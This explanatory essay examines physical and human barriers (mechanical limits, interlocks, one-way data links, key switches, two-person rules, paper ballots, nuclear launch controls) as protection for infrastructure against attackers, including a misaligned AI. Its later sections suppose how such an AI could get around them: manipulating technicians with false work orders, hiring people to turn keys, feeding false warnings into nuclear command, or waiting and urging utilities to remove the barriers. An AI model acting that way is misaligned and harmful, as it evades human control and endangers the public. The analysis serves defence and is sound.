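The security researcher Dan Geer distinguishes random breakdowns from deliberate attacks in *A Rubicon* (2018), an essay for the Hoover Institution. Suppose a waterworks has two identical pumps, each with a 1 percent chance of breaking on any day. If the breakdowns are independent, both pumps will fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days on average. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the first pump's controller can use it on the second as well, so the spare adds very little protection against an attack. A hand pump would add more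 because it has no controller.

According to Geer, manual mechanisms seldom share a weakness, while software mechanisms nearly always do. Maersk's many copies of its directory shared one, and NotPetya wiped every copy except one that happened to be offline.

Geer concludes that society needs "an accessible, continuously exercised analog option". It needs to act soon because the manual systems that still exist have already paid for themselves, and rebuilding them after they had disappeared would be unaffordable. Cash is Geer's main example. In 2018 Massachusetts was the only US state that required shops to accept it. Geer thinks such laws protect freedom as well as security, since they let people who dislike digital services live normally without them.

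### What Congress ordered

Geer supported a bill that senators had first introduced in 2016, after the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. Congress passed a later version, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, as part of its defence bill for fiscal year 2020. The Act required the Energy Department to run a two-year pilot programme in its national laboratories with volunteer energy companies. Participants would look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical control systems, including the use of "analog and nondigital control systems", Utility Dive reported. A working group would then write a national engineering strategy.

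The Act was modest, although it sounded like a return to manual switches. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the bill, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), puts the cost at $11.5 million over five years and notes that the bill gave no agency new regulatory powers. Some specialists still thought it went in the wrong direction. "We don't need to disconnect from the internet," said Ian Thornton-Trump, the head of security at the insurer AmTrust Europe, quoted in Security Today (2019). He wanted companies to block control of their systems from the internet, or allow it only with proper protection.

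The Energy Department set up a task force that produced a searchable table of more than 75 existing security standards, a model design for electricity companies' control networks, and a list of 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems. The task force also wrote the National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, which the department released in June 2022. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* says the International Society of Automation, which writes industrial standards, was incorporating the model design into its own documents.

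These documents are useful, but the results they list do not include a trial of analog backups at a working utility. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* describes the final report as "coming soon". The Act therefore shows bipartisan support for the idea but provides very little evidence about how well analog backups work or what they cost.

### Putting the worst outcome out of reach

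The strategy grew out of work at Idaho National Laboratory, which tests the security of power and water equipment for the US government. Engineers who follow the laboratory's approach, called cyber-informed engineering, assume that a determined attacker will eventually get into any digital system, so they design equipment to limit the harm an attacker can do once inside.

In the laboratory's essay *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson explains that engineers first identify the functions that must not fail and find out exactly how the plant delivers them. They then change the design so that no digital command can cause the most catastrophic failures. Steffenson says the aim is not to disconnect everything.

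In February 2021, the setting for lye at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Waterworks use small amounts of lye to make water less acidic, but large amounts are dangerous. An operator noticed and changed it back. Officials blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably done it by mistake. If a plant's dosing pump is too small to deliver a dangerous amount even at full speed, no hacker, careless employee or misaligned AI could poison the town by changing the setting, although any of them could still turn the pump off.

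According to *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, the controls that Idaho National Laboratory recommends act at "the physical and algorithmic levels", so some of them are digital. A limit that exists only in the controller's code may stop a mistake, but an AI that could rewrite that code could remove the limit.

### What each barrier takes away

Each of the common barriers weakens at least one of the five conditions of reach.

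| Barrier | Condition it weakens | What software can still do | How the barrier can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical relief valve or speed limiter | Actuation, beyond a safe limit | Stop the equipment, or run it badly within the limit | It sticks, or someone sets it wrongly |
| Hard-wired interlock | Actuation of a dangerous combination | Anything the interlock allows | Staff bypass it to save time |
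| One-way data link | Access from outside | Read whatever the plant sends out | Someone carries a program in or adds another connection |
| Local key switch | Authority to change a program | Send ordinary operating commands | Staff leave the key in the wrong position |
| Two-person rule | Authority, and actuation if people work the switches | Prepare the action and supply the information | Both people believe the same false report |
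| Paper ballots with audits | Persistence of a false count | Miscount until someone checks | Nobody checks, or someone tampers with the ballots |

Most of these barriers don't make a plant less legible to an AI. A plant with relief valves and a one-way link can still collect data from every pump and use an AI to predict breakdowns, so its owner keeps many of the benefits of digitization.

The best evidence for hard-wired interlocks comes from a series of medical accidents. An interlock is a circuit that physically prevents a machine from doing something unless a condition holds, as when opening a microwave's door cuts the power. The Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, had interlocks that blocked dangerous doses. Its successor, the Therac-25, relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993) found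 that one of the software errors that caused the overdoses had also been in the Therac-20, where, with the interlocks in place, it only blew fuses and hurt no one.

A one-way data link is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other. Readings can leave the plant, but no command can come back along the same fibre. American nuclear power stations use such links to protect their most important systems. The drawback is that a specialist working remotely can see a fault but cannot fix it.

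On some industrial controllers, a person has to turn a physical key before the controller will accept a new program. This protects the controller only if staff turn the key back afterward. The safety controllers that the Triton malware attacked had such a key, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. Many controllers also read the key's position through software, which an attacker with deep enough access might make the controller ignore, so a switch that physically breaks the circuit is safer.

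### Paper ballots

Paper ballots let people check a computer's count. By most estimates, about 98 percent of the votes in the 2024 US election had a paper record. Many states now check a sample of those records after each election. Some use a risk-limiting audit, in which officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot.

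The "risk limit" is the greatest chance that a wrong result will pass the audit. In the simplest version of the method, with two candidates and a limit of 5 percent, officials can expect to read about 6 ÷ m² ballots, where m is the winning margin. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 6 ÷ 0.1², or 600 ballots, however many people voted. A margin of one point requires about 60,000. Checking by hand therefore takes little work except in close elections, where changing a few votes could also most easily change the winner.

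After a very close presidential result in 2020, Georgia counted all of its roughly five million ballots by hand. The count found several thousand votes that counties had missed, and it confirmed the winner.

A paper ballot is a safeguard only if it records what the voter wanted. Some voters choose candidates on a touchscreen machine that then prints the ballot. In a mock election at the University of Michigan, Bernhard and colleagues (2020) made the machines print one wrong vote on every ballot. Without any prompting, only 6.6 percent of voters reported the error to a poll worker. An audit of the paper ballots would have confirmed the wrong votes. Ballots that people mark with a pen avoid this problem.

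### Nuclear command

The United States puts several human steps between an order to launch a nuclear missile and the launch. To launch a Minuteman III, two officers in an underground launch centre have to turn their keys together, and officers in a second centre normally have to do the same. The president, who can give the order alone, is not subject to this rule.

Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in the network that carries messages to missile crews. The United States is now modernizing its nuclear command, communications and early-warning systems, work that the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 would cost $79 billion over ten years. The new equipment will be easier to repair, since hardly anyone makes parts for the old machines, but it will probably also have more software for an intruder to attack.

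Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 said that a person would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on these weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress passed a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action. Russia was not part of these statements, and none of them lets one country inspect another's systems.

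The word "informing" in the American policy is important because an AI that could not turn a key might still make people believe that an attack was under way. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the report. If one AI system had processed both the satellite and radar data, Petrov might have had no independent source to check against.

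Danzig was worried about this in 2014, before AI was part of the discussion. In the talk *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2015), he pointed out that a country may panic and strike first if it doubts it could retaliate after an attack. Each nuclear power therefore has a reason to want its rivals' command systems to work. Danzig proposed that the United States, China and Russia agree to stay out of one another's command systems, although it would be hard to tell whether all three were complying.

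### A thousand plants with the same controller

In a hypothetical case, a thousand plants use the same controller, and a flaw lets an attacker damage machinery at the 600 that are reachable from outside. If half of those 600 have independent mechanical limits, the attacker can damage machinery at only 300. If instead all 600 have a key switch that someone must turn in person, an attacker with ten crews, each visiting one plant a day, would need 60 days to reach them all.

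| | Damaged after 1 day | After 10 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barriers | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Mechanical limits at half the exposed plants | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Someone has to visit each plant | 10 | 100 | 600 |

Key switches give the owners of the 600 plants time, though they do not make any plant safe forever. If police catch the ten crews after ten days, 500 plants escape damage. The attacker could finish in a day by sending 600 crews, but that would be much harder to keep secret. With two people in each crew, the attacker would need 1,200 helpers instead of 20. If each helper has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody reports it is about 82 percent with 20 helpers and about 1 in 170,000 with 1,200.

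Mechanical limits, by contrast, permanently protect the plants that have them but do nothing for the rest. They also protect machinery better than they protect service. The attacker could still shut down all 600 plants, but the 300 with limits could restart once staff had cleaned up the controllers. The other 300 might have to wait for new equipment, which often takes two years or more for a large power transformer.

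The example treats every plant as equally important. In practice, a few large plants may serve most customers, so fitting limits to those plants first would protect far more than half of the supply.

### Efficiency, safety and upkeep

Many infrastructure owners would object that they automated for good reasons. Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* that the efficiency gains from AI are too large to abandon and that some infrastructure has become too complex to run without machine learning. Some plants would also be more dangerous without automation. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Enterprise Risk Management* (Ohrt, Wright and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a highly hazardous process may be impossible to run safely by hand.

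Even a simple mechanical device can be worse than its digital replacement. Older steam turbines have a spring-loaded bolt that flies outward and shuts off the steam if the turbine spins too fast. Many power stations have replaced it with electronic sensors, partly because staff can test them without overspeeding the turbine.

Danzig's proposal answers most of this objection because it leaves operations digital and requires only an independent safety device. A power station could keep both the bolt and the sensors. It would then have to maintain both, and the bolt might occasionally stop the turbine when nothing is wrong.

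A barrier that protects against one danger can also make another worse. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors. Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated that the doors cost American airlines about $40 million a year, or $800,000 for each life saved, compared with $180 million per life for air marshals. The doors may still save lives overall, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

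Nobody has comparable figures for industrial plants. In 2024 Idaho National Laboratory asked the research organization MITRE to find ways to measure the value of cyber-informed engineering, according to the laboratory's *CIE Benefits Quantification*. Steffenson argues that redesigning a plant once is becoming cheaper relative to continual spending on digital defence. This is plausible, since attackers keep improving and a relief valve needs no software updates, but the essay gives no cost figures.

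The need for parts and skills is a more serious problem for Geer's argument that existing manual systems are cheap to keep. In Britain, BT has been closing its old telephone network, whose lines carry their own power and can work during a blackout. Spare parts and engineers who understand the equipment have become scarce. In 2024 BT postponed the closure to January 2027, partly to protect people whose emergency alarms depended on the old lines. The network had paid for itself long before, but it was still expensive to maintain. A relief valve is much easier to keep, because factories still make them and plumbers know how they work.

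### False air gaps and people with keys

Some systems that are meant to be isolated from the internet are still connected to it. In interviews about military bases, researchers writing for Lawfare repeatedly heard that "air-gapping is a myth", because people had connected the equipment to get new functions. In an example from the National Academies, a utility takes its control system off the internet but links it to an office billing computer that is online.

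This is a strong objection to relying on disconnection alone, but it matters less for an undersized pump or a relief valve, which work even if an intruder controls the whole network. A utility can also inspect a valve more easily than it can prove that nobody has added a modem.

An AI could also use people to get around a barrier, by hiring someone to turn a key or sending a false work order to the technician who already has it. A two-person rule helps only if the second person has a separate way to check the reason for the request. Two technicians who receive the same false work order from the same computer provide little more protection than one. Mechanical limits are better here too, because a person told to unbolt a relief valve is more likely to wonder why than one told to turn a key. Even so, someone willing to sabotage a plant in person can defeat almost any of these devices.

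### Who would pay to keep the barriers?

Steffenson points out that the companies with the most to lose from sabotage also have strong short-term reasons to stay connected. Connections save money every day, while the value of resilience is almost impossible to measure until something goes wrong. Sabien's story of two investment firms, in which the careful firm loses to its rival, suggests that voluntary barriers would gradually disappear.

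A rule that applies to every company would remove that disadvantage. Danzig recommends regulating only the most critical private systems, and telling owners what result to achieve but not how. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act did not create such rules. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an article by Franklin Kramer and two colleagues, says the Environmental Protection Agency has no clear legal authority to impose broad cybersecurity requirements on water systems.

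Funding might work where regulation has stalled. Communities in Idaho have a better chance of winning state grants for water systems if their plans include cyber-informed engineering. Paul Menser reports in *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (2025) that 45 percent of those who responded to the state's call said they would include it. Andrew Ohrt, a water specialist quoted in the article, says about 80 percent of the necessary changes are fairly simple. But the United States has some 45,000 water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many lack staff and money. A Senate bill would spend $600 million a year on water cybersecurity, or $12,000 per system if divided equally among the country's roughly 50,000 systems. That might pay for some valves and switches but not for another employee.

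### Slower defence

A one-way link blocks remote access for the owner's security team as well as for intruders. Updates have to wait until someone visits the site, and staff may be too slow to stop an attack that unfolds in seconds. If AI lets attackers find flaws faster, these delays will become more dangerous.

Installing updates is already slow, though. Danzig describes a retailer with 100 stores that first tests an update in two or three of them, leaving the rest vulnerable in the meantime. A mechanical limit protects machinery while it waits for an update. It is even more useful against flaws that no update will fix, which Lee and Conway's figures suggest are most of the flaws in industrial equipment.

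Owners can also make a barrier work in only one direction. For example, software could be able to close a valve that only a person on site can reopen. Defenders could still close it quickly in an emergency, but an AI could not reopen it to restart something dangerous. This works well for a chemical plant that is safe when it stops, but not for a hospital's water supply, where an AI could do harm just by closing the valve.

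### An AI that can wait

These barriers offer little protection against an AI that has no need to attack infrastructure, such as Karnofsky's AI workers on rented servers. An AI with its own robots would not need to recruit human crews to visit plants, and one that had built its own power stations would not need anyone else's.

A patient AI might also wait for people to remove the barriers themselves. Menser reports that most American water systems are decades old and still have analog equipment, which makes it easy to go back to manual operation. The waterworks in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, did so after hackers shut down its system in November 2023. But this advantage will disappear as utilities modernize. An AI advising a utility could speed that up by truthfully pointing out that the old switches cost money and are almost never used.

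A delay is still worth having. In the thousand-plant example, sixty days would give people a good chance to discover what was happening, and a few extra years before AI could run its own industry would give researchers longer to learn how to control it. But people would have to use the time. Utilities could also require separate approval to remove a barrier, so that it does not happen unnoticed whenever someone replaces a pump.

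### A few hard limits or a less digital society?

The proposals differ most in scope. Geer wants to preserve a non-digital alternative across much of daily life, while Danzig and Idaho National Laboratory would add barriers only where failure would be disastrous.

The evidence favours the narrower approach, especially for irreversible actions. The interlocks on the Therac-20 prevented overdoses without making the machine less useful. Paper ballots let officials count by computer and still correct a false result before anyone takes office. In both cases people kept nearly all the benefits of automation. There is no similar evidence that society could afford a manual version of everything, and the pressure to save money would be much harder to resist across thousands of services than for a few dozen kinds of dangerous equipment.

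Actions that warrant non-digital barriers might include launching nuclear weapons, running large machines past their safe limits, and releasing toxic chemicals. Trading halts and DNA screening already slow other risky actions, but both run on software, so they would need a separate physical or human check to stop an AI that controlled the computers.

Thornton-Trump would say that even this goes too far if good digital security could do the same job. That was easier to believe in 2019 than it is now, when AI models are finding thousands of security flaws. Geer's objection is harder to answer, because he argues that dependence on software is too tangled for anyone to estimate, so any list of critical systems will leave something out. Before June 2017, few people would have listed a Ukrainian tax-accounting program as a threat to world shipping. A more general backup, such as cash or two-way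 radio, may be worth its cost as protection against unforeseen failures, even though it would not stop a turbine from tearing itself apart.
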